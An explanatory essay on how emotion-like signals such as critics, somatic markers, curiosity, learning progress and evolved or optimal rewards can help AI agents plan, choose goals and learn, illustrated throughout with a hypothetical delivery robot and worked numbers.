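Planning is easier when the agent computes its own discomfort. In most reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, and the agent has to try actions to find out what reward they bring. LeCun's agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change its predicted discomfort, then adjust the plan to lower it. This works well for steering angles but poorly for choices such as left or right at a fork, where the agent has to search through the alternatives. The world model also handles only one task at a time, so the agent can't use it for anything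 else while planning. LeCun therefore has the agent train a fast policy to imitate its planned actions, so that it can move through a familiar corridor without planning.

He concludes that such agents "will inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". Pain, pleasure and hunger would come from the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation from the critic's anticipation of outcomes. Fear in this design is therefore a value estimate. Broekens abandoned that interpretation because a well-known danger would stay frightening forever, but this persistence is useful for a planner. A flat battery does as much harm on the thousandth day as on the first, so the robot has to keep avoiding it even when it is no longer a surprise. "Inevitably" is still a strong word, because a chess program also estimates how likely it is to lose from a given position, and few people would call that estimate fear.

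LeCun's design was a proposal that had not been tested in experiments. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview from Meta AI, where he then worked, listed training the critic among the open problems. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be fixed so that learning can't corrupt it, but Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody yet knows how to design a suitable one.

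### A low battery and a wrong forecast

Suppose the delivery robot has a parcel on board and very little charge. It compares two plans, with discomfort in invented units:

| Plan | Discomfort now | Predicted later discomfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Charge | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Charging is less comfortable at first because the parcel is late, but delivering will probably leave the robot stranded. So the robot charges, whereas a robot that considered only its immediate discomfort would deliver.

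Suppose the critic learned its forecasts when the battery was new, and predicts a later cost of 2 for delivering instead of 9. The total for delivering falls to 3, so the robot sets off. The error is in the critic, since the intrinsic cost and the world model are both correct. If only one forecast is wrong, the choice reverses when the forecast for delivering is below 4 or the forecast for charging is above 8. If both forecasts are too low by the same amount, the choice stays the same, because only the difference between the totals matters.

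The robot can learn from this mistake. If the trip later leads to a loss of 9, a critic with a learning rate of one half raises its forecast of the loss from 2 to 5.5, and the robot charges next time. With a learning rate of one tenth, the forecast rises above 4 only after four flat batteries.

Overestimating a future loss is harder to correct than underestimating it. Suppose the robot gets a better battery, so that delivering at low charge would reduce its future well-being by only 2, but the critic still predicts a loss of 9. The robot keeps charging instead of making the trip, so it never gets the experience that would correct the prediction. It needs to try the trip occasionally or simulate it accurately.

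Simulating further ahead makes the robot less dependent on its critic, but the number of action sequences to compare grows quickly. With three possible actions at each step, there are 27 sequences of three steps and 531,441 sequences of twelve. Errors in the world model also build up with each step. The planner picks the sequence with the lowest estimated cost, and the more sequences it compares, the more likely it is that the chosen one looks best only because the critic has underestimated its cost.

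### Somatic markers

Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, proposed in the 1990s, holds that people also judge imagined outcomes by emotional signals. When someone considers an option that resembles a past disaster, the old emotion partly returns and marks the option as bad. They can then reject it without working through all its consequences. The signal may travel through a "body loop", in which the brain senses a change in heart rate or sweating, or through an "as-if body loop", in which the brain areas that represent the body respond as if it had changed. The as-if loop is closer to LeCun's critic, since both attach a learned forecast to an imagined situation.

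Much of the inspiration came from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. The best-known modern case is EVR, a man who had this damage after surgeons removed a tumour (*Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*). His intellect and memory remained above average, according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*. Yet he could spend hours choosing a restaurant. He compared seating plans and menus, drove to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still couldn't decide, according to the original case report, which Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023) quote in *Economic and social values in the brain*. He also put all his savings into a business with a man of questionable reputation, against the advice of his family and friends, and went bankrupt.

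EVR resembles a planner that can simulate outcomes but has trouble scoring them. One patient isn't enough to establish this, so Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others devised the Iowa gambling task. Players draw 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card earns the player money, but some also incur a loss, and nobody tells the players which decks are good.

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
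|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players at first favoured decks A and B, then gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to A and B. Electrodes on the skin showed that healthy players also began to sweat slightly before drawing a card, especially from a bad deck. The patients sweated after wins and losses but not before drawing. In LeCun's terms, they seemed to have a working intrinsic cost but a faulty critic.

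### What the gambling task can show

Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected in 2004 that healthy players might consciously know which decks were good. Bechara's team had asked players vague, open-ended questions about the game. Maia and McClelland asked 20 players specific ones, such as how much they expected to win or lose on average from each deck, and found that the players had useful knowledge much earlier than Bechara's team had reported. This suggests that players can solve the task without any unconscious emotional hint. But the study did not measure sweating, so it can't rule out that players also had such hints. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports that defenders of the hypothesis reply that somatic markers need not be unconscious or replace reasoning.

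In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) counted the draws from each deck in that study. The 20 players who answered Bechara's original questions drew from deck B 27 times on average and from deck A only 14.4 times, although the two decks lose the same amount overall. They seem to have favored B because it loses less often. They drew just 27.95 times from the good deck D, which, like B, loses once in ten cards. Players who answered more detailed questions did better, drawing 32.6 times from D and 21.95 times from B, perhaps because the questions drew their attention to the totals. Given this second group's preference for D, Chiu and colleagues go too far in suspecting that people have no farsighted strategy in this task at all, but healthy players are clearly a less reliable standard than the original results implied.

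The sweating is also weaker evidence than it first seemed. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined results from studies of healthy people. Across 15 studies, the correlation between anticipatory sweating and success at the task was 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. Across eight studies, the difference in sweating between good and bad decks was smaller, at r = 0.10. Simonovic and colleagues think that journals probably published positive results more readily than negative ones, so the true effects may be smaller. Sweating also shows arousal but not valence, so it can't distinguish dread from excitement.

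Messimeris and colleagues add that people with other kinds of brain damage also do badly at the gambling task. In the lesion studies they review, patients with ventromedial damage rate monetary wins as pleasant, as healthy people do, and learn normally in simple tasks where an option always brings the same reward. They most consistently have trouble revising a value once circumstances change. In one experiment, patients who had eaten their fill of a food kept choosing the picture that went with it. The gambling task requires this kind of revision because deck B pays out eight times before its first loss.

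The comparison with LeCun's design still holds, but more narrowly. These patients have something like an intact intrinsic cost and a critic that is slow to update, although their brains can apparently still learn the value of actions by another route. The review also found that most such patients make everyday choices readily, if less consistently than other people, so the hours EVR spent choosing a restaurant are not typical. The damage may even help at times, according to *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage*, which compared 17 patients, only one of whom had damage on both sides, with 33 healthy people.

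In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls rejects the bodily part of the hypothesis. He argues that because the brain has to evaluate a stimulus before the body can react to it, there is little reason to send the result through the body and back before deciding. The as-if loop avoids this objection by leaving out the body, but it is then hard to distinguish from an ordinary value estimate. An engineer can use learned forecasts in a robot without settling whether bodily reactions such as sweating help people decide.

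### Choosing by expected feelings

Damasio's markers help to screen options. Barbara Mellers and colleagues went further in *Decision Affect Theory* (1997), arguing that people choose between gambles by predicting how they will feel about the results. They asked people to rate their feelings after winning or losing and found that the amount of money was only part of the explanation. Surprising results had more effect than expected ones, and any result felt worse if the alternative had been better. For a gamble with two possible results, A and B, a simplified version of their formula is

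pleasure of A = u(A) + d × (u(A) − u(B)) × (1 − p)

where u is how much the person values each result, p is the probability she gave to A, and d is the weight of the comparison. Take d = 0.5, and let each pound be worth one unit. Winning £8 on a one-in-five chance, with nothing otherwise, gives 8 + 0.5 × 8 × 0.8 = 11.2. Winning £10 on a nine-in-ten chance gives 10 + 0.5 × 10 × 0.1 = 10.5. The smaller win is more pleasant because it was less likely.

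To choose, the person averages the predicted pleasures, weighting each by its probability. If elation and disappointment have the same weight, they cancel out in the average. The average for the £8 gamble is then 1.6, its expected value, so predicting feelings doesn't change the choice. If disappointment has twice the weight of elation, the average falls to 0.96, and she would rather have a certain £1. Anticipated feelings therefore change such decisions only when elation and disappointment have different weights. LeCun's basic formula has no term for disappointment, so his robot would not turn down a good gamble just to avoid disappointment.

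People who choose by predicted feelings also need their predictions to be right. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert called these predictions affective forecasts, and found that people usually overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues asked university lecturers how happy they would be in the years after being granted or denied a permanent post. The lecturers expected a large difference, but among people who had already received a decision, those granted a post were not significantly happier than those denied one. Gilbert and Wilson's explanation is that people underestimate how well they will come to terms with bad news, and that they focus on the event and forget what else will occupy them.

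Linda Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that part of this error comes from how researchers word their questions. People often predict how they will feel about an event, but researchers later ask them how they feel in general. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the error also appears when the two questions match.

Exaggerated forecasts do not always lead to bad choices. If the robot's critic doubled every later penalty, delivering at low charge would total 19 and charging would total 8, so the robot would still charge. Exaggeration can change the choice when one option has a higher penalty now but a lower one later. Suppose the battery is half full and the parcel is urgent, so that delivering has a penalty of 1 now and 4 later, while charging has a penalty of 4 now and 2 later. Delivering is better, with a total of 5 compared with 6 for charging. If the critic doubles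 the later penalties, delivering totals 9 and charging totals 8, so the robot delays the urgent parcel to charge.

A robot has one advantage over people in correcting such errors. Wilson and colleagues found that people also tend to remember an event as having affected them more than they reported at the time, which hides the mistake in their forecast. LeCun's agent stores the discomfort it measured at each step, so its critic can learn from an accurate record.

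### Sutskever's case for built-in emotions

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after "a stroke or an accident". The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution hard-coded the way emotions modulate the human value function, and that people may need this modulation to act effectively. He thinks emotions are useful in so many situations because they are simple, although he noted that hunger guides people badly where food is abundant.

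Sutskever's story is weak evidence. He did not name the patient, but the details resemble EVR's, except that the patient struggled to choose socks rather than restaurants and had an accident rather than a tumour. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), questioned whether the man had really lost all emotion and whether the damage had spared the rest of his thinking. These doubts were guesses, made without looking up the case. The lesion studies nevertheless support the first doubt, since patients with this kind of damage still enjoy winning money. They also give little support to the idea that evolution hardwired the damaged part, because these patients have the most trouble updating values they have learned. In LeCun's design, evolution's contribution would correspond to the intrinsic cost, and experience would shape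 the critic.

Sutskever also discussed how value functions could speed up training. When a language model learns by reinforcement learning to solve a long problem, it may take many thousands of steps before it receives a score, and that one score is then used to train every step. A value function can be used to estimate much earlier whether the attempt is going well, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever conceded that a value function mainly saves time, and that a model could learn the same things without one, only more slowly. For a program that practises in simulation, slower learning may only mean more computing time. Speed matters more for a robot that learns from real flat batteries and collisions, because it will have more of them if it learns slowly.

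He also said that value functions did not play a prominent part in training such models at the time. Published work from around then partly supports this. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 without a critic. The model wrote several answers to each question, and training compared each answer's score with the group's average. ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) restored the critic and made several other changes. It scored 60.4 on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, against 50 for the company's earlier method without a critic on the same base model. Both projects date from early 2025 and do not show whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now use critics.

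## How can emotion-like signals give an agent its goals?

A critic can compare delivering with charging only because the designers have already decided what is good and bad for the robot. Suppose there are no parcels on Sunday. The robot could learn to use the goods lift, map the basement or stay in its dock, and its reward function gives 0 for all of these. A reward function provides a way to rank actions, but not to check whether its rewards are the right ones. The designers could add a reward for using the lift, but then they would have chosen the goal themselves, and they would have to choose another once the robot had mastered the lift.

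*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) uses two human decisions to illustrate the difference between choosing an action under a fixed reward and choosing a new goal. Someone deciding where to forage wants food wherever she goes, while someone deciding whether to have a baby faces a choice that will change what she finds rewarding. Choosing a new goal also goes further than learning new priorities among existing goals.

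### Goals that promise a good surprise

Any rule for choosing goals looks like another objective function, a quantity that a learning system tries to maximise, so one can ask where that function came from. Gershman proposes a "subjective function", whose definition depends on features of the agent itself. For example, how much a chess player could still improve depends on the player and changes as they learn, whereas a chess rating applies the same standard to everyone. Somebody still has to build the subjective function into the agent, so the question of where it came from doesn't quite go away, but one function can produce a long series of goals.

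In his model, goal choice is a decision problem that sits above ordinary learning. At the upper level the agent picks a goal state g, and this choice defines the reward at the lower level:

R_g(s) = 1 if s = g, and 0 otherwise

The agent then learns a policy for reaching g in the usual way. To pick the goal, it uses expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the errors it expects along the way:

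U_g(s) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s)

E is the average over possible outcomes, V_g(s) is the value the agent would achieve, and V̂_g(s) is its critic's current estimate of that value. While the critic is frozen, the sum collapses as before, and the policy with the highest U for a given goal is also the best policy for reaching it. The rule therefore matters only when the agent compares goals.

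Here are three goals for the robot's free Sunday, with invented values:

| Goal | Achievable value, V | Present estimate, V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goods lift | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Roof (no way up) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dock is too easy and the roof is impossible, so the robot practises with the lift. As it learns, its estimate for the lift rises to 0.6 and U falls to 0. But the lift also goes down to the basement, which the robot could not reach before. The achievable value of a basement storeroom might now be 0.5, while the robot's estimate for the storeroom is still 0, so the storeroom becomes the next goal. The rule could lead to open-ended learning in this way.

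A robot that stopped pursuing goals it had mastered would be useless for deliveries, so Gershman also considers a mixture of value and expected error, V − (1 − α)V̂, where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, the lift at first scores 0.44 and the dock 0.18. Once the robot has learned to use the lift, the lift's score falls to 0.12, below the dock's.

The rule needs two forecasts that differ, one of what the agent could achieve and one giving its critic's current estimate. If the robot knew it could achieve 0.6 with the lift, it could correct its estimate from 0.2, and U would be 0 before it left the dock. Gershman accepts that an agent may not know the best policy for a goal when it chooses, and suggests using another policy instead, such as the best one for its current goal. Nobody knows yet how well this would work. He reports no simulations and says the framework is not yet fully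 worked out as a practical algorithm.

Overestimates cause a different problem. If the critic put the lift at 0.9 instead of 0.2, U would be −0.3, and the robot would avoid the trip that could correct the mistake. Gershman sees a parallel in people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic testing. The parallel may support the theory as an account of human psychology, but avoiding correction is a poor feature in a robot. An agent that sought out large errors of either sign would not have this problem, but it would also go to places that are worse than it expected.

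Some of the best evidence that people choose goals in this way comes from children. Chu and Schulz (2023), whose experiments Gershman describes, asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, and most took one within easy reach. When children were instead invited to play a game to get the pencil, they tended to choose pencils they had to jump for. This is consistent with children seeking surprise, since an easy pencil offers none, but a simpler explanation is that they like jumping.

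### A preferred mixture of emotions

An agent could also aim to balance several signals instead of maximizing one. Gros describes such a scheme in *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences* (2021), having first set it out in *A generic framework for task selection driven by synthetic emotions* (2019). His example is a program that can play chess, play Go or answer questions in a chat room, and must decide for itself which to do next.

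After each game, the program classifies the experience. Winning is satisfying. A game is challenging if the chance of winning fell dangerously low at some point, or if the program often had many promising moves to consider. It is boring if the estimated chance of winning stayed high throughout, say above 70 per cent. The program records how often each activity has been satisfying, challenging or boring. It also has a "character", a preset list of how often it should experience each emotion:

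C = (P_S, P_C, P_B), with P_S + P_C + P_B = 1

If the program spends a share q_α of its time on activity α, and that activity produces emotion i with frequency p_i^α, its overall experience of that emotion is

p_i = Σ q_α p_i^α

where the sum runs over the activities. The program sets the shares q_α to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions:

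D = Σ P_i ln(P_i / p_i)

Here the sum runs over the emotions, and D is 0 only if experience matches character exactly. The program then picks its next activity at random, using the shares as probabilities, with some extra exploration so that it can find out about new activities. An invented example with two games shows the effect:

| | Satisfaction | Challenge | Boredom | Mismatch, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
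| Character | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Chess only | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.107 |
| Go only | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.092 |
| Half chess, half Go | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The program alternates between activities because its character includes some boredom, and Go alone doesn't provide enough. A program that looked for the single best activity would play only Go. Each target frequency is a set point that the program can exceed or fall short of.

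Luck can upset the balance for a while. Gros defines an emotional drive as the target frequency minus the recent frequency, M_i = P_i − p_i(N), where N is the number of recent activities counted. If weak opponents have made five of the last ten games boring, the drive for boredom is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the program can correct this by choosing Go. As the program improves, more of its chess games become boring, so it should gradually spend less time on chess without anyone changing its character.

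A designer can treat money or points as another emotion with its own target frequency. A program that had been earning them more often than its target would then have a reason to stop. This behavior might make a companion well balanced, but few owners would want it in a delivery robot.

Gros used the games only as an illustration. He reported no results from them and wrote that detailed tests had yet to be developed. He wanted the emotions to be abstract enough for designers to add new activities easily, and objected that win rates mean nothing in a chat room. But his example of boredom depends on the chance of winning, so a chat room would need a separate definition of boredom. The designers also set the agent's character. The agent itself works out only how to divide its time, which is a more modest achievement than finding new goals.

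### Curiosity and the noisy television

Researchers have tested curiosity far more thoroughly than either of these schemes. In the simplest version, an agent predicts its next observation and receives an intrinsic reward equal to the squared prediction error. Unlike δ, this error concerns observations rather than reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this signal alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never saw the score and received no signal that a game had ended.

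One version still scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes harder to predict as the game goes on. Losing brings back the familiar full wall, so the agent learned to stay alive, although nobody had rewarded survival. Burda and colleagues suggest that the results are partly due to game designers, who arrange games so that progress brings new things to see. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, curious agents did no better than random ones, or did worse.

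An agent with this kind of curiosity may get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because it can never predict the next picture and so the reward never runs out. When Burda and colleagues put a television that the agent could control into a maze, the agent learned much more slowly. The delivery robot could get stuck in the same way at a window overlooking a busy street.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem and its first remedy both go back to work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The remedy is to reward errors that shrink over time. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a recent version:

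intrinsic reward = expected log error before the last update − log error now

If an update halves the robot's error in predicting the lift, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. Its error in predicting the static doesn't change, so the average reward for the static is zero. Hou and colleagues train a second network to estimate the error before the update. Comparing single predictions from the old and new models would be simpler, but the difference can be negative even when the new model has learned something.

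They tested this in Mountain Car, a simulated car in a valley, after replacing its usual rewards with three randomly placed ones. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table gives the average share of possible states that agents visited over five runs:

| What the agent is rewarded for | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
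| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Surprise about things it can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress was the most robust to noise, but agents seeking disagreement or surprise explored more when there was none. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the variation between runs. The drop from 90.9 to 12.8 per cent is much harder to attribute to chance. It shows a limit of an earlier remedy, which was to ignore whatever the agent can't affect, because here the agent has an action that switches the noise on.

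### Picking goals by progress

Learning progress can also select whole goals. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, built an agent from a language model that learns by reinforcement learning in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. The agent estimates its competence C(g), the probability that it will succeed at goal g, and compares this with its estimate from some time earlier:

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

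It then chooses goals with probabilities proportional to their progress. Suppose the delivery robot's success with the lift has risen from 20 to 50 per cent, while its success at docking has fallen from 95 to 75 per cent because of a worn wheel. The progress scores are 0.3 and 0.2, so it practises the lift 60 per cent of the time and docking 40 per cent. Because the scores are absolute values, the agent also returns to skills it is losing. A goal it has never tried shows no progress, so Gaven and colleagues have the agent choose entirely at random at first, then reduce the share of random choices to a fifth.

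The hard part is estimating the agent's competence at a huge number of goals. Testing every goal regularly is slow, and updating only the goals the agent practises misses how one skill helps with another. Gaven and colleagues use the language model's representation of each goal, which places goals with similar meanings close together. Success at one goal then raises the estimate for those near it. Their agent did about as well as one that used groups of goals drawn up by experts. When new goals appeared during training, it was the only agent tested that mastered them all.

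Language models don't necessarily choose like this on their own. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Nobody paid the human players extra for learning recipes or told them that a test on all the potions would follow. People got 40 per cent of their attempts right while choosing freely and 64 per cent in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during free choice but much worse in the test, because they had found a recipe that worked and kept brewing it.

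An agent that valued progress would have moved on from a solved potion, since there was no more progress to make on it. The two models' choices look more like those of an agent that values success, although we can't tell from behaviour alone what signal, if any, produced them. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes, so not all language models show this pattern. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and asking it to think step by step narrowed the gap somewhat. All five models are older ones, and Molinaro and colleagues caution that newer models may behave differently.

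### Must a final goal be a feeling?

People often end up explaining their goals in terms of feelings. In the online essay *What are Emotions?*, the author asks people what they ultimately want, and they name something like money or status. Asked why, they guess that it will make them feel happy or accomplished, then get annoyed when the author asks whether the feeling is all they want. The essay calls money and status material goals and happiness an emotional goal. It argues that whoever feels an emotion values it automatically, whereas something has to shape a person into valuing money.

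A stricter theory holds that only feelings are final goals, and that everything else becomes a goal by predicting them. A child enjoys a cookie, so the sight of cookies comes to predict enjoyment. Later she learns that money buys cookies, cinema tickets and a warm flat. After enough repetitions, she wants money without thinking of what she would buy with it. A critic learns the values of states in much the same way. Some evidence suggests that people's goals work like this. Gershman cites an experiment by Cushman and Morris (2015) in which people kept pursuing a goal that had brought reward before, even when this was a worse choice overall. A model that learned the value of goals from prediction errors behaved similarly.

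If the theory is right, the value of money should fade once money stops leading to anything pleasant. A goal that kept its value after many disappointments would have to get that value from something other than the pleasant results it leads to.

Several goals look like counterexamples to the strict theory. *What are Emotions?* says its author wants to make kinetic sculptures, but not for the sake of any feeling. People are not always reliable about their own motives, though. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, who by 2014 held the record for the most pubs visited, at 46,495. That goal seems arbitrary, but Masters may well have enjoyed the pubs and expected to be proud of the record. People with addictions keep making elaborate plans to get a drug after its pleasure has faded, but the strict theory can explain this too, because relief from withdrawal is a feeling.

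Life insurance is harder for the theory to explain. A mother who buys it wants her children to have money after her death, when she will feel nothing. A defender of the theory could say that she is buying peace of mind now, but most parents would still buy the insurance even if a pill gave them the same peace of mind for less money and left their children with nothing. The mother's peace of mind depends on her caring what happens to her children, so it can't be the only thing she cares about. The defender could suggest a further hidden feeling, such as guilt about taking the pill, but a theory that can add a feeling to explain any choice doesn't predict which choice people will make.

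The conversations in the essay are weak evidence for the strict theory. People justifying a goal to a stranger look for a reason the stranger will accept, and hardly anyone questions happiness as a reason. The conversations show the final reason people give for a goal, which may not be what moves them to act.

Feelings could still explain where a person's goal came from without being the goal themselves. In Gershman's model, expected prediction error leads the robot to choose the lift as its goal, but after that its reward is 1 for reaching the lift and 0 for everything else, including pleasant surprises. An artificial agent's final goals don't have to come from feelings either. The delivery robot's designers made each parcel worth +10 directly, without giving the robot any signal for enjoying deliveries.

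## Do emotion-like rewards make agents learn or behave better?

Rewarding the robot only for deliveries can be a poor way to teach it, even though deliveries are what its designers want. A new robot that wanders at random may take hundreds of steps to deliver anything, and until then it gets no reward to show which corridors are useful. A small extra reward for entering a corridor it hasn't visited lately might bring the first delivery much sooner. The designers would then use the corridor reward in training but judge the robot only by its deliveries.

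### Evolved evaluators

An animal can't learn from how many grandchildren it will have, because the result comes too late, but evolution has given it earlier signals to learn from, such as pain and the taste of food. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an innate way to evaluate its actions, and that this evaluator has to evolve along with the behaviour.

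Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, had already built a simulated world on this principle. Its agents ate plants, ran from carnivores and reproduced if they stored enough energy. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The first evaluated the agent's situation and stayed fixed for life, and the second chose actions. Whenever the evaluation rose from one step to the next, the second network learned to make the last action more likely. Evolution, rather than the programmers, determined what the first network favoured, because agents born with one that favoured carnivores left few descendants. Populations that could both evolve and learn tended to survive longer than those that could only evolve or only learn.

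Because those agents learned from changes in an evaluation, the inherited network functioned much like a critic. Later simulations evolve the reward itself. In Kanagawa and Doya's *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, each agent inherits its parent's reward function with small mutations, then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. As expected, positive rewards for food evolved from random starting values. Rewards for movement evolved towards either a slight penalty or a large positive reward, so the same pressure to survive can produce agents with quite different preferences.

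### Training on one number, judging by another

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), turned this idea into a definition. Let F(h) be the fitness of an agent's whole life history h, which might be the number of meals it ate. The optimal reward function r* is the one that gives the highest average fitness to an agent that learns from it:

r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

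E is the average over the environments the agent might be placed in and over chance events in its lifetime. The agent observes only r, never F. It searches for behaviour that collects r, while the designer runs an outer search for the r that leads agents learning from it to the highest F.

Their main experiment used a 6 by 6 grid divided into four rooms, with a box in two of the four corners. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened a box, the box stayed half open for one step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately. An open box closed with probability 0.1 per step. The agent was hungry except for one step after each meal. Fitness was the number of meals in 10,000 steps. Reward could depend on hunger and on the state of the two boxes, but not on the agent's location.

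Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions in 200 sampled environments, trying each function with several learning rates and amounts of exploration. They compared the best reward function overall with the best "fitness-based" reward, which depended only on whether the agent had just eaten.

| Situation | Best fitness-based reward | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
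| Just ate, one box open | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other open | −0.005 | 0.2 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other closed | −0.005 | 0.1 |
| Hungry, no box half open | −0.005 | −0.01 to −0.05 |

The best reward function rewards agents for opening boxes, even though opening a box doesn't increase fitness until the agent eats. Agents trained with it ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents trained on the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close, which took ten steps on average, longer than the walk to the other box. In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function again rewarded opening them, so the agents had practised the route before there was anything to eat. Agents trained with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of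 the time, but were too busy opening them to eat.

The search included every fitness-based reward on its list, so the winner could hardly have done worse than any of them. The winning reward's form is more informative, as are the small negative values in the last row. These values make the critic's starting estimates, which are near 0, too high, and this encourages exploration. Even the best fitness-based reward used small negative values, and rewards that gave exactly 0 for hunger did far worse.

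A second experiment shows how large the effect can be when an agent has a more serious handicap. Three dead-end corridors each end in a spot where a worm may be. The agent cannot see the worm until it stands on it, and when it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent plans with a model of the world that assumes its present observation contains everything relevant, so it keeps no memory of which corridors it has just checked. After a meal, its model predicts food where food used to be. The second reward Singh and colleagues offered it was

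reward = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this place. An action from the previous step scores 0, and one it last took ten steps ago scores 0.9. Over 10,000 steps, the average number of worms was:

| Training signal | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
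| Best mixture | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating, which is what its designers measure, does far worse than one that moves at random. This is partly because it can't remember which corridors it has checked. With that memory, the reward for eating might be enough. Singh and colleagues argue that a major function of rewards that differ from the designers' goal is to compensate for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a poor view of the world. An agent with unlimited time and an adequate model would do best if rewarded for the goal itself.

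Designers can add rewards without changing the goal by using what Andrew Ng and colleagues called shaping rewards in 1999. They choose a number Φ(s) for every state, perhaps higher near the charger, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step's reward. Along any route, these additions cancel except for the starting term, as the value estimates do in a sum of prediction errors, so the best policy stays the same. Shaping has the same effect as giving the critic different starting estimates, and the effect wears off as the agent learns. It could therefore speed up the robot's first deliveries, but it would not help the worm-eater, whose best policy under its own faulty model is to stay where the food used to be.

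Emotion-like rewards also have to be the right size. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put food and water in two corners of the same 6 by 6 grid. Only eating added to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best fitness-based reward punished thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it helped, so the penalty was about as hard to set as the reward it supplemented. If the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agents drank often but ate little.

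### Appraisals as rewards

Unlike the rewards above, those in *Emotion-based intrinsic motivation for reinforcement learning agents* (2011), by Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva, came from a theory of emotion. They turned four appraisals into numbers that an agent can compute while it acts: how new a situation is, how relevant it is to the agent's goals, how much control the agent has, and how pleasant it is. The agent's reward was a weighted sum of these numbers and the ordinary task reward. As in the optimal-reward experiments, a search found the weights that gave the highest fitness in each environment. In several simulated foraging worlds, agents with well-chosen weights achieved higher fitness than agents that received only the task reward, and overcame some of the limits on what they could perceive.

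This is decent evidence that appraisals can serve as useful rewards, but weak evidence that they make especially good ones. The weights differ between environments, so a designer has to search for them or happen to guess them correctly. The task-only agent is also the easiest baseline to beat, as the worm experiment shows. A fairer baseline would use four other signals unrelated to emotion, with their weights tuned in the same way.

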